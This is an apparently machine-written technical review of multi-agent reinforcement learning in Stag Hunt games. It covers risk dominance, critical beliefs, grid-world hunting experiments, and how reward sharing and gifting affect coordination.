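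Ordinary learners therefore ended up foraging both where foraging was clearly risk-dominant and where it may not have been. They almost never hunted together even at a penalty of 2, so the comparison can't show how much further a penalty of 10 would reduce joint hunting.

Monster-Hunt also has several cooperative equilibria. In some, both agents wait in a corner or at an edge for the monster to come to them, which yields less reward than chasing it together. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* reports that MAVEN, a method for improving exploration in groups of agents, found the corner strategy without any change to the rewards. Better exploration was thus enough to find some form of cooperation.

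Escalation gave a similar result. With a penalty of 0.9L, ordinary PPO found no cooperative equilibrium, although the first joint step carries no risk. PPO may have failed because Tang and colleagues' agents had to remember the length of the streak, whereas Peysakhovich and Lerer's could see it. An agent that does not distinguish the safe first step from the riskier ones that follow may learn to avoid the light altogether.

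### Recent multi-step experiments

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' attitude to risk instead of the payoffs. In their game, two agents on a 9-by-9 grid each pick up a stag or hare token, then meet to settle the payoff. Hares are near the starting points and stags are in the corners. Two stags pay 4 each, two hares pay 2 each, and a mismatch pays 2 to the hare-holder and 0 to the stag-holder. Both deviation losses are 2, so p* is 1/2 and neither outcome risk-dominates the other, although they call the hare outcome risk-dominant.

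Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hares, while less risk-averse and risk-neutral agents settled on stags. This is what one would expect from a tie. In the measure of risk aversion that Gonzales and colleagues give as their main example, an agent with risk aversion a should choose the stag only if its partner will do so with probability above

1/(1 + e^(−2a)).

This is 1/2 for a risk-neutral agent, 0.73 at a = 0.5 and 0.88 at a = 1. Risk aversion therefore has a similar effect to a larger penalty but doesn't change the rewards that agents receive while exploring, so it is useful for separating the two effects. However, Gonzales and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed.

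No published study appears to train language models by reinforcement learning in a multi-step Stag Hunt, vary the payoffs and report how often the models reach each equilibrium. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models in multi-step games, but these are social dilemmas such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) uses a grid-world Stag Hunt, but to test whether language models can stand in for human teammates.

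### Separating risk from the cost of exploration

A larger penalty raises p*, but it also increases the loss from accidentally meeting the stag before agents have learned to coordinate. Both effects reduce hunting, so experiments that vary only the penalty can show that hunting declines as risk increases, as predicted, but not that risk dominance is the cause.

Games with a shared team reward suggest that the cost of exploration can be enough by itself. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a grid world in which at least two predators must catch a prey together. A joint catch earns the team 10 points, and a lone attempt costs it a penalty P. An agent that holds back while its partner tries to catch the prey shares the penalty, so for two predators next to a prey,

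p* = P/(10 + 2P).

p* is below 1/2 for every P, so the joint catch is always risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Yet VDN, an algorithm that estimates the team's value as a sum of one value per agent, learned to catch the prey at a penalty of 2 (p* = 0.14) but failed at a penalty of 4 (p* = 0.22).

The partner's initial behaviour may explain the difference. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar game in which each agent has six actions: four moves, staying still and catching. A partner choosing among them at random would try to catch the prey 17% of the time, which is above the critical belief at a penalty of 2 and below it at a penalty of 4. The match could be a coincidence, since more than two predators may be near the prey and their behaviour changes during training. But we would expect this match if p* matters as a threshold on what partners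 actually do and 1/2 has no special role.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the penalty more widely in a game with eight predators. Every algorithm did well with no penalty. As the penalty rose towards 5, agents trained with existing algorithms stopped trying to catch the prey and earned almost nothing. Agents trained with a new algorithm still succeeded at a penalty of 5, so the failures depended on how the agents learned as well as on the payoffs.

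A better test for selfish agents would vary the penalty while keeping p* fixed. In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant worth 1 with a penalty of 3, a plant worth 2 with a penalty of 1, and a plant worth 2.5 with no penalty all give an event-reward p* of 1/2. Agents would hunt equally often in all three games if p* alone determined the outcome. If the main obstacle were the penalties incurred while exploring, they would hunt most often in the game with no penalty, unless the more valuable plants drew them away from the stag first.

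## Grid-world experiments that vary how hard the stag is to catch

A larger penalty for meeting the stag alone raises p* and also makes agents lose more reward when they explore. Yasir and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the event rewards fixed and changing where the agents and the stag start and how the stag moves. The event rewards therefore can't explain any difference between versions of the game in whether agents hunt or forage.

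The game adapts Markov Stag Hunt, with two agents, one stag and two plants on a 5-by-5 grid. Each agent gets 25 if they are on the stag's square together. An agent there alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2 whether or not the partner is also on it. After its first reward, an agent stays frozen on its square while the other carries on, and the episode ends once both have received a reward. This makes the game much closer to a matrix game than the original is, because an agent can't collect several plants in the time it takes to catch a stag.

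From the event rewards, a player who deviates alone loses 25 − 2 = 23 at the stag equilibrium and 2 − (−1) = 3 at the forage equilibrium, so

p* = 3/(23 + 3) = 3/26, or about 0.12.

An agent should go for the stag even if it expects its partner to be there only one time in eight. By this measure the game is a very easy Stag Hunt, and Yasir and colleagues chose the payoffs to strongly favour hunting.

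### Eight versions of one hunt

The experiments vary three features of the game, each with two settings. The agents start either in the two upper corners or on random squares. The stag starts either in the centre or on a random square. During the episode, the stag either follows the nearest agent or moves to a random neighbouring square. The labels in the table list these settings in this order, with F for a fixed start or a following stag and R for random.

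| Version | Agents start | Stag starts | Stag moves | What independent PPO learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | corners | centre | follows | much hunting |
| RFF | random | centre | follows | much hunting |
| FRF | corners | random | follows | much hunting |
| RRF | random | random | follows | much hunting |
| FRR | corners | random | wanders | much hunting |
| FFR | corners | centre | wanders | foraging |
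| RFR | random | centre | wanders | foraging |
| RRR | random | random | wanders | foraging |

Each agent had its own PPO learner, shared no parameters with its partner and saw the position of everything on the grid. Yasir and colleagues ran five training runs per version, each with 1,000 iterations of 4,000 steps. They used the pair's combined reward per episode to judge what the agents had learned. This reward is 50 if the agents always hunt together and 4 if they always forage.

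In the first five versions, the average combined reward rose well above 4 but did not settle at 50. Yasir and colleagues describe this as a mixed strategy of hunting and foraging. The agents may not have been mixing deliberately, since a pair that always tried to hunt but sometimes failed would also score between 4 and 50. In the last three versions, the combined reward rarely exceeded 4, so the agents almost always foraged.

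The way the stag moves is a better guide to the results than the number of random features. All four versions with a following stag led to hunting, and three of the four with a wandering stag did not. Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to "environment complexity", by which they mean the number of random features. But FFR has one random feature and ended in foraging, while RRF and FRR have two each and ended with much hunting.

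The exception, FRR, is hard to explain. The stag's random starting square does not seem to be the reason, because it rarely puts the stag close to both agents. The agents start in the upper corners, so both are within two steps of the stag only when it starts in the middle of the top row, which happens in about 4% of episodes. In RFR, where the agents start at random around a central stag, both are that close in about 24% of episodes, yet those agents foraged. With only five runs per version, the difference may be due to chance, such as which rewards the agents happened to find first.

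The agents still foraged after longer training with tuned settings. For each of the three foraging versions, Yasir and colleagues tried five combinations of seven training settings, then trained for 12,000 iterations, or 48 million steps, with the combination that earned the highest reward. The settings included a bonus for keeping behaviour random, which the original runs had lacked. The result is good evidence that the original runs were not simply too short. It is weaker evidence about the settings, because five combinations is a small search over seven settings. Choosing by reward also does little to find settings that favour hunting if the agents forage in all five trials.

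### Foraging was not the risk-dominant equilibrium

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the agents in these three versions converged to the "risk-dominant Nash equilibrium". They call foraging risk-dominant because it minimises the risk that the partner won't cooperate, but that describes the safe equilibrium. Hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium, since p* is 3/26 and the squared deviation losses are 529 for hunting and 9 for foraging.

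One could object that the event rewards leave out how difficult the hunt is. Yasir and colleagues provide the means to check this, since they also built an empirical payoff matrix for each of the three versions. Their foraging policies came from ordinary training, and their hunting policies from agents that had first practised in a game where plants were worthless. They averaged the rewards for each pairing over 5,000 episodes. The table gives the mean of the two players' payoffs, but the products and critical beliefs use each player's own payoffs. (The calculations of p* and deviation losses in this section are this reference's own, not published results.)

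| | FFR | RFR | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 15.28 | 10.79 | 8.38 |
| Hunter beside a forager | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Forager beside a hunter | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Both forage | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Product of losses from leaving hunting | 178 | 79 | 42 |
| Product of losses from leaving foraging | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| p* for each player | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.19, 0.19 |

Hunting is payoff-dominant in all three, and also risk-dominant by a wide margin. The agents therefore settled on an equilibrium that neither criterion selects.

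The payoffs in these matrices depend on which policies Yasir and colleagues sampled, and the hunting policies were far from perfect. If every episode without a joint catch gave an agent between −1 and 2, the hunting pairs caught the stag together in roughly 60% of episodes in FFR, 40% in RFR and 30% in RRR. A hunter paired with a forager averaged about 0.4 points instead of −1, which suggests that it often collected a plant. Hunters that never collected plants would score lower in that pairing.

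Even so, only very bad hunters would reverse the result. A forager earns about 2 at most, and a lone hunter can't do worse than −1. An agent that switches from foraging to hunting alone therefore loses at most about 3, so hunting is risk-dominant whenever two hunters paired together earn more than about 5 points each. They would earn that much by catching the stag together in 23% of episodes, even if they were mauled in all the others.

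Untrained agents don't have such policies. A pair that has barely learned to chase the stag may earn less than 2 points each from hunting. An empirical matrix that used these early attempts as "hunt" would not be a Stag Hunt, because foraging would earn more even when the other agent hunts. The matrices above describe a choice between two skills, but most of the difficulty for these learners may be in learning to hunt.

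### What a learner compares with p*

Let q be the probability that the partner is on the stag's square when the agent steps onto it. The agent's expected reward for that step is 25q − (1 − q), and a plant gives 2, so the stag is the better choice when q is above 3/26. This threshold equals p*, but the learner compares it with q rather than with 1/2.

Early in training q is very low. If the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, q is 1/25, or 0.04, and the stag is worth an average of 0.04 points. The agents therefore have little reason to avoid the stag, unlike in Monster-Hunt, where running into the monster lost points on average. But a plant is worth 2 points, which is far more than the stag's average. As both agents learn to go for plants, q falls further, and so does the stag's average value.

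Joint hunts sometimes happen by accident. If, as a crude approximation, both agents jumped to a random square on every step, a batch of 4,000 steps would contain about 330 episodes, and about two of those would end with a joint catch. The agents would occasionally receive the 25 points, but PPO would average them with the rewards from many more lone encounters.

Two agents that both hunt the stag can have the same problem, because they must arrive on the same step. If each agent's arrival time is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps, the chance that they arrive together is 1/10, still below the 3/26 needed to make hunting the better choice. Each would do better to take a plant, even though its partner always hunts. Hunting becomes the better choice only if they narrow the window to eight steps or fewer. This problem doesn't arise in a matrix game, where two agents that both choose "hunt"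 always catch the stag.

The same comparison also fits the success of the agents that first practised with worthless plants. Without the plant reward, stepping onto the stag is worthwhile when q is above 1/26, which is just below 1/25. This difference is too small to be strong evidence, but making the plants worthless clearly removes the main alternative to an uncertain hunt.

The probability of 1/25 is an average, but these agents can see each other and so can respond to where their partner is. A partner that is one step from a given square and picks at random among its five moves (including staying still) lands there with probability 1/5, which is above p*. An agent could therefore gain by hunting only when its partner is close. But its network has to learn to distinguish these situations from the many in which the partner is too far away, and it has few examples to learn from before both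 agents start heading for the plants.

A following stag probably makes this easier. It tends to end up next to one agent, so the other can approach both at once. Two agents that meet can also wait for the stag to come to them. A wandering stag moves independently of the agents, so an agent that moves towards it may be moving away from its partner.

A patient pair could still do well with a wandering stag. If they waited together on one square for 100 steps before it reached them, each agent's 25 points would be worth 9.2 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Yasir and colleagues used, which is more than four times the value of a plant taken immediately. The wandering stag is therefore worth catching, but it is difficult for the agents to discover this.

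Yasir and colleagues considered whether successful hunting was simply too improbable in these versions, but rejected this because agents that had practised could do it. The success of practised agents doesn't show that agents are likely to learn to hunt from scratch. Nobody appears to have measured q during training in this game, which would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, joint encounters should make up a larger share of all encounters with the stag in the versions where agents learned to hunt, and this difference should appear before their rewards begin to rise.

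### One controller for both agents

As a baseline, Yasir and colleagues trained a single PPO policy that received both agents' observations, chose both their actions and maximised their combined reward. This policy had no partner whose intentions it could be unsure of, and it would lose nothing if one agent gained at the other's expense. If distrust were the main obstacle, using a single controller should therefore remove that obstacle.

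The controller failed in the same three versions. In the other five, its results varied more between runs than those of independent agents, and even in FFF the final strategies differed greatly between some runs. Yasir and colleagues take this as a sign that independent interaction helps agents deal with the social dilemma. A simpler reading is that the controller faced no social dilemma and still often missed the best strategy, so distrust isn't needed to explain the independent agents' failures either.

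The arithmetic for the controller is similar to that for a single agent. If it sends one agent to the stag and the other is not there, the first loses 1 and the second can still earn 2 from a plant, for a total of 1. Foraging with both is worth 4 and a joint catch is worth 50. Stepping onto the stag is therefore worthwhile when

50q + (1 − q) > 4,

or when q is above 3/49, about 0.06. That is roughly half the threshold for an independent agent, but still above 0.04. A controller that begins by moving its two agents at random would also be drawn to the plants.

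A single controller's failure is not conclusive, because a single controller has problems of its own. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), eight predators hunt eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. At least two predators must be next to a prey to catch it, and the team is penalized for a lone attempt. A PPO policy that received all the predators' observations at once achieved a positive return only when there was no penalty. Separate policies did better under a penalty, but they learned slowly and ended below the best result. The paper attributes the central policy's failure to the large number of observations it had to process and to an inefficient way of combining them.

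Yasir and colleagues' grid is much smaller, and their independent agents already saw all of it, so the same difficulty should be milder there. But the predator experiment shows another limitation of central control. There were too many joint actions to handle directly, so the central policy had a separate action distribution for each predator. Sharing a controller removed any conflict or distrust between the predators, but the controller still chose each one's action independently while exploring, so two predators would attack the same prey together only by chance.

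Even a controller that chooses joint actions has to try the good ones. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, with two predators and two prey, using tables of values instead of neural networks. Their game is not a Stag Hunt, because one predator can capture prey alone, but it separates having a table of joint actions from having enough experience to fill it in. Each team trained for 200,000 episodes on a 5-by-5 grid and on an 8-by-8 grid.

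On the small grid, predators that took the best joint action in their table caught prey 42% faster in one setting, with fast prey and unlimited stamina. On the larger grid they gained nothing in any setting. There the agents had reached only about half of the 11.3 million possible states, most of them once or twice, and had mostly never tried the joint action that was actually best. This fits the view that central control can't make up for a lack of joint experience.

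### A stag that runs away and a plant that needs time

Peysakhovich and Lerer had already noticed that the difficulty of finding a strategy can affect which equilibrium learners reach. In their Markov Stag Hunt, the stag usually chases the nearest agent. When they made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it. They attribute this to the low chance that both agents would step onto the stag at the same time while exploring.

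This is the same explanation as for Yasir and colleagues' wandering stag, but the evidence is weaker. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention the result in passing and give no numbers. They also say that it held "even for reasonably large gore penalties", which is odd, because a large penalty would discourage hunting anyway. The result supports their explanation only if hunting also failed at small penalties, which is probably what they meant.

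Together, the two papers suggest that agents learn to hunt a chasing stag more easily than one that wanders or flees, even though a chasing stag usually meets untrained agents one at a time.

The Harvest game, in which plants are worth more once they mature, shows the same effect without a moving target. Making plants take longer to mature doesn't change the payoffs at either equilibrium, but it makes waiting riskier for an agent whose partner is still behaving carelessly.

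An agent that reaches a young plant first can take 1 point now, or wait beside the plant and get 2 if it matures before the partner takes it. Without discounting, waiting is better if the plant's chance of surviving to maturity is above 1/2. In Harvest, a young plant has a fixed probability of maturing on each step. If the partner has a 10% chance of taking the plant on each step that it doesn't mature, the plant survives to maturity 71% of the time when the young stage lasts 5 steps on average, and 42% of the time when it lasts 15. Against this partner, the agent should therefore wait in the first case and take the plant immediately in the second.

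Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that when the young stage is short, untrained agents have a good chance of finding mature plants by accident, and that once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. The second agent learns to cooperate more easily here than in a stag hunt, where both agents have to be in the right place on the same step. An agent that leaves young plants alone helps its partner find mature ones, however clumsily the partner moves.

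### Relative overgeneralisation

Agents in a cooperative team may judge a joint action by what happens while their partners are exploring. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation, a term from earlier work by Panait and colleagues. In its example, two hunters have cornered a dangerous animal. Attacking together would succeed, but attacking alone leads to serious injury, and each hunter's partner begins by acting at random. If the injuries outweigh the successes on average, a hunter that learns a single value for "attack" will learn to avoid attacking.

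All team members receive the same reward in these games, so no agent has a selfish reason to hold back. In the predator game from the previous section, a joint catch earns 10 points and a lone attempt incurs a penalty P. The threshold p* is therefore P/(10 + 2P), and the joint catch is always risk-dominant. A learner can still fail to find the joint catch when the chance q that an exploring partner joins in is below p*.

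If a partner picks at random among the game's six actions, q is 1/6, which is less than p* when the penalty exceeds 2.5. At a penalty of 2, trying to catch the prey is worth 0 points on average and holding back is worth −0.33, so trying is better. At a penalty of 5, trying is worth −2.5 and holding back is worth −0.83, so holding back is better.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that varied only exploration, and its results can be compared with these numbers. The experiment used QMIX, an algorithm that gives each agent its own action values and combines them so that raising any one of them never lowers the team's estimated value. Agents choose a random action with probability ε and their highest-valued action otherwise. In the standard setting, ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps.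 The experiment also included runs in which ε fell over a million steps and runs in which it stayed at 1 throughout training.

| Penalty | p* | Better reply to a random partner | QMIX, ε falls over 50,000 steps | QMIX, ε falls over a million steps or stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | catch | learns to catch | not reported |
| 2 | 0.14 | catch | fails | learns to catch |
| 5 | 0.25 | hold back | fails | fails |

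Comparing q with p* explains this pattern. If a partner's highest-valued action is currently something other than catching, it tries to catch the prey only when it explores, so q is ε/6. At a penalty of 2, q stays above p* only while ε is above 6/7. With the standard decline in ε, that lasts about 7,500 steps, which leaves little time to learn that catching is worthwhile. With the slower decline to the same minimum, it lasts about 150,000 steps, and if ε stays at 1, it lasts for all of training. At a penalty of 5, q is below p* from the beginning, and more random exploration of this kind can't raise q above 1/6.

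The match is encouraging, but the calculation is simplified. The game has eight predators, so more than one potential partner may be near a prey, and QMIX does not calculate exactly the average used here. The paper's explanation is similar but comes from an analysis of the algorithm. At a penalty of 2, learning can end at the best joint action for any ε, but as ε approaches zero, it can also end at joint actions in which nobody tries to catch the prey. There are far more of these, so the agents are likely to settle on one of them.

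Exploration has two opposite effects in this game. Some randomness lets agents discover that their partners might join in, and reducing it too early can lock them into holding back. But the partner's random actions also make a joint attempt look so unrewarding. Lowering ε helps only once the partner's preferred action is to catch.

The problem also affects algorithms that do not learn a value for each action. The same paper reports that MAPPO, a version of PPO in which agents share a centrally trained value estimate, also did poorly in the predator game under large penalties. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) found a similar failure in a one-shot game where only the agents with the highest signals should act. Adding a penalty for coordination failures among agents with similar signals made all the existing methods it tested much less successful. The paper's own method, which lets each agent's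 choice depend on the other agents' possible actions, remained reliable. Removing that dependence brought the failure back.

Böhmer and colleagues attribute the problem to algorithms that cannot represent the difference between catching with a partner and catching alone. Their method, which learns values for pairs of actions, was the only one they tested that solved the harder predator games. Estimating a separate value for every joint action would also remove the averaging, but eight agents with six actions each have 1,679,616 joint actions, and the algorithm would need to try enough of them to learn which are good.

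In Yasir and colleagues' game, each agent can see the other's position but not its next move. The position gives the agent at least some of the information needed to tell a joint hunt from a lone one. But when the stag wanders, the partner's position is a poor guide to whether both agents will reach the stag on the same step. This may be why PPO settled on the plants even though a pair of trained hunters earned at least four times as much.

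## Reward sharing and gifts between agents

In Yasir and colleagues' hunt, agents foraged even though stag was risk-dominant. In many other Stag Hunts, a lone hunter loses so much that forage is risk-dominant. A designer who controls training can change the payoff matrix an agent learns on by counting part of its partner's reward as the agent's own. The new matrix can have a different risk-dominant equilibrium.

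### How sharing changes the critical belief

Peysakhovich and Lerer give a prosocial agent the utility

U_i = (1 − a)R_i + aR_j,

where R_i is its own reward, R_j is its partner's and a is its level of prosociality. An agent with a = 0 is selfish, one with a = 1/2 weighs both rewards equally, and one with a = 1 cares only about its partner.

Sharing makes no difference when both players do the same thing, because they get the same reward. When they mismatch, the lone hunter's utility becomes (1 − a)g + ac and the forager's becomes (1 − a)c + ag. A prosocial agent therefore loses (h − c) + a(c − g) by leaving the stag equilibrium and (m − g) − a(c − g) by leaving the forage equilibrium. The sum of the two losses stays the same, so

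p*(a) = [m − g − a(c − g)] / (h + m − c − g).

Since c is greater than g, p* falls as a rises. With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −6, p* equals (7 − 7a)/8. A selfish agent (a = 0) needs to be 87.5% sure that its partner will hunt before hunting itself. The threshold is 1/2 at a = 3/7 and about 0.44 at a = 1/2.

Equal sharing makes stag risk-dominant in every symmetric two-by-two Stag Hunt. At a = 1/2, a mismatch is worth (c + g)/2 to both players. The loss from leaving the stag equilibrium is h minus this amount, and the loss from leaving the forage equilibrium is m minus the same amount. The first is larger because h > m. (If a mismatch is worth more than m, joint foraging stops being an equilibrium at all.)

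The margin by which Stag is risk-dominant can be very thin, though. When c = m, the formula simplifies to p*(a) = (1 − a)p*(0), so equal sharing halves p*. In the 2/1/g matrix with g = −100, p* falls from 0.990 to 0.495. This makes Stag risk-dominant, but it is still the better choice only if the partner hunts almost half the time.

### One prosocial agent or two

Peysakhovich and Lerer's main theorem is that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's prosociality, and that joint hunting becomes the only outcome learning reaches once one of the two agents is prosocial enough. The second result does not hold if an agent starts out certain about its partner.

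Setting p*(a) to zero gives the level as

(m − g)/(c − g).

At this point, the prosocial agent does at least as well by hunting as by foraging, whatever its partner does. It therefore learns to hunt, and a selfish partner that keeps meeting a hunter learns to hunt too. The result extends to games with more than two strategies if every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt. Both players then rank the equilibria in the same order, so when one agent moves towards a better equilibrium, its partner learns to follow.

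When c = m, however, the required level is 1, so the agent has to ignore its own reward completely. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid levels above 1/2 because an agent with a higher level may learn a policy that is bad both for itself and for the pair, whereas an agent at or below 1/2 gives up reward only when the pair's total rises. They therefore compared a = 0 with a = 1/2. Their matrix experiments used c = m, so the guarantee does not cover them.

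One equal-sharing agent may not be enough to make hunt risk-dominant. In the 2/1/g matrix, it is enough only if g is above −1. At g = −6, for example, an equal sharer and a selfish partner have critical beliefs of 0.44 and 0.875, which sum to more than 1, so forage is still risk-dominant.

The gradient model that Tang and colleagues used for their theorem shows how much this matters. From random starting points, a pair reaches the stag in that model when its two starting probabilities of hunting add up to more than the two critical beliefs. For g = −6 this gives:

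| Pair | Sum of critical beliefs | Risk-dominant equilibrium | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 1.75 | forage | 3% |
| One equal sharer | 1.31 | forage | 24% |
| Two equal sharers | 0.875 | stag | 62% |

Making one agent an equal sharer raises the chance of stag about eightfold without changing which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Only the sum of the two agents' sharing levels matters in this model, so a selfless agent with a selfish partner would do as well as two equal sharers.

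In Peysakhovich and Lerer's policy-gradient experiments on the 2/1/g matrix, prosocial pairs did not always reach the stag, but they did so more often than selfish pairs. Having one prosocial agent in a pair was almost as effective as having two. The difference was smaller than in the model at g = −6, and either the agents' softmax policies or their optimiser, which rescales each gradient, could have reduced it.

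### Groups of five

A single prosocial agent can have less influence in a larger group, depending on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network, where each picked one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, four outer agents play only with the one in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little effect, and sometimes even several did not help.

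The critical belief explains the difference. An outer agent in the star has only one partner, so it should hunt if the central agent hunts often enough. In the full network, an agent that always hunts makes up only a quarter of each other agent's neighbours. At g = −6, a selfish agent should hunt only if its neighbours hunt at least 87.5% of the time on average.

Sharing worked worst in the weak-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each gets A times the lowest effort in the group minus the cost of their own effort. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best at the highest one. The group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

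In this game, all five players already benefit equally when the lowest effort rises, so sharing rewards changes only how much weight an agent gives its own cost. For a prosocial agent that puts half the weight on its own reward and half on the group average, a unit of effort costs 0.6 instead of 1. If the other four players choose at random, all of them choose the maximum once in 1,296 times. Raising effort from 4 to 5 is then worthwhile for a selfish agent only if A exceeds 1,296. For the prosocial agent, A still has to exceed about 778.

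### Why one prosocial agent helps in Harvest but not in Markov Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared selfish, mixed and prosocial pairs in their grid worlds and in Escalation Pong. Prosociality generally improved coordination. The effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt, and in Harvest when the risk was extremely high. A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt.

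In Harvest, both agents gain if they leave young plants to mature. For an agent that shares rewards equally with its partner, taking a young plant is worth 1/2. Waiting is also worth 1/2 if the partner takes the plant first, and 2 if the plant matures. Waiting is therefore at least as good as taking the plant, whatever the partner does, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to do the same.

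In Markov Stag Hunt, a forager gets the same reward from a plant whatever its partner does, so c = m, and an agent that shares rewards equally still has to rely on its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that even a prosocial agent will learn to avoid the stag, because the stag chases agents and usually meets them one at a time when they are untrained.

If both agents are prosocial, each has an extra reason to join a partner that is about to meet the stag. With a penalty of 10, joining turns the partner's loss of 10 into a gain of 5 and earns the agent 5. An equal sharer values this at 10 points, compared with 5 for a selfish agent. But a selfish partner soon learns to stay away from the stag, so an agent that is the only prosocial one in the pair has few chances to help.

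### Shared rewards in Monster-Hunt

Making hunting risk-dominant may not be enough for agents to learn the best equilibrium. In Monster-Hunt, equal sharing halves the p* calculated from the event rewards, from 4/7 to 2/7, which makes hunting risk-dominant. Tang and colleagues trained policy-gradient agents on a shared reward as one of their baselines, with three random seeds, and these agents still missed the best equilibrium. Tang and colleagues conclude that reward sharing is insufficient for complex games played over time.

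The agents' early experience helps explain this. If each agent's reward is the average of the two, an agent that meets the monster alone loses 1 point instead of 2. Untrained agents are together only about 4% of the time, so an encounter is worth about 0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.76 points to them. This is better than the −1.7 for selfish agents, but agents that share rewards still learn to avoid the monster. An agent would break even if its partner were there one time in six.

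### Gifts that leave the equilibria unchanged

Reward sharing requires someone to change what the agents maximise. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) left the agents selfish but let them give reward away. Each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and, at the same time, whether to give its partner 10 points, which are deducted from its own reward.

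In their Stag Hunt, joint hunting pays 2, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone pays −2, −6 or −10. They call the three versions low, medium and high risk, and p* is 3/4, 7/8 and 11/12 respectively. They check the risk-dominance criterion correctly, which many papers do not. The product of the losses from leaving joint hunting is 1 in all three games, while the product for joint foraging is 9, 49 or 121.

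A selfish agent in a one-shot game always earns more by keeping its points. Wang and colleagues prove that no agent gives anything at a pure equilibrium and that allowing gifts neither removes nor adds pure equilibria. Any effect of gifts must therefore arise during training. In one run, both agents gave often at first but stopped as they learned to hunt.

They trained pairs of deep Q-networks 1,024 times in each game. The games with more players and more rounds below use the medium-risk payoffs.

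| Game | Reached stag without gifts | Reached stag with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (p* = 0.75) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (p* = 0.875) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (p* = 0.917) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, all connected | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, all connected | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds with the same partner | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts clearly helped at medium and high risk, although about four in five pairs still ended up foraging. The drop at low risk is small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. The ten-round game differs because agents can respond to what their partner did in the previous round, which may create new equilibria.

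Wang and colleagues say that gifts help because they make hunting less risky for the receiver. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift raises both payoffs equally, so p* stays the same. In the paper's gradient equations for the game, the gifts an agent receives cancel out.

Those equations point to an effect on the giver instead. Giving reduces the giver's own reward, so learning moves probability away from the two actions that include a gift. The two actions without a gift become more likely, and whichever the agent already chooses more often tends to gain more probability. An agent that starts out favouring the hunt can therefore move further towards it even when its partner hunts less often than p*. If every agent ended up with the action it favoured at the start, about one pair in four would hunt at any level of risk. The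 results with gifts, between 19% and 22%, are close to this and hardly vary with risk. Deep Q-networks don't follow these gradient equations, so this is at best a partial explanation. They might also credit a gift to whatever action they were trying when it arrived, which would make hunting alone look profitable for a while.

### Payments that depend on what the partner does

A payment only to lone hunters would change p*. If a forager at g = −6 had to pay k points to a partner who hunted alone, the loss from leaving the stag equilibrium would rise from 1 to 1 + k, and the loss from leaving the forage equilibrium would fall from 7 to 7 − k. Any k above 3 would make stag risk-dominant, which an unconditional gift of 10 can't do. Equal sharing changes the deviation losses as much as a payment of 3.5, so it would too.

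*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) covers a more general case, in which two players choose payment policies for the agents that learn on their behalf. It proves that at every equilibrium of such a game, neither player is worse off than without payments. This doesn't guarantee that the players will hunt stag, since they would also be no worse off if they kept foraging.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents LASE, an algorithm in which each agent in a multi-step game gives its partner a share of its reward. The share is larger when the partner's action raised the agent's expected return above its average under the partner's predicted behaviour.

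The test of LASE used an 8-by-8 grid where a hare is worth 1, a stag is worth 10 divided among the agents that catch it, and an agent leaves after its first successful hunt. LASE came close to the maximum total of 20, which requires catching two stags. But with two hunters, each gets 5 for catching a stag together, 1 for catching a hare and nothing for hunting a stag alone, so p* is only 1/5 and stag hunting is already risk-dominant. The result is evidence that LASE's gifts can help agents coordinate over many steps, but not that they overcome risk dominance.

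Agents that maximised the group's total reward did worse in the same game. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule that hunters leave after a successful hunt and then no longer receive a share of what the others catch. Agents therefore put off hunting until the last few steps and often missed their chance to catch a stag together.

### Exploitation and unwanted incentives

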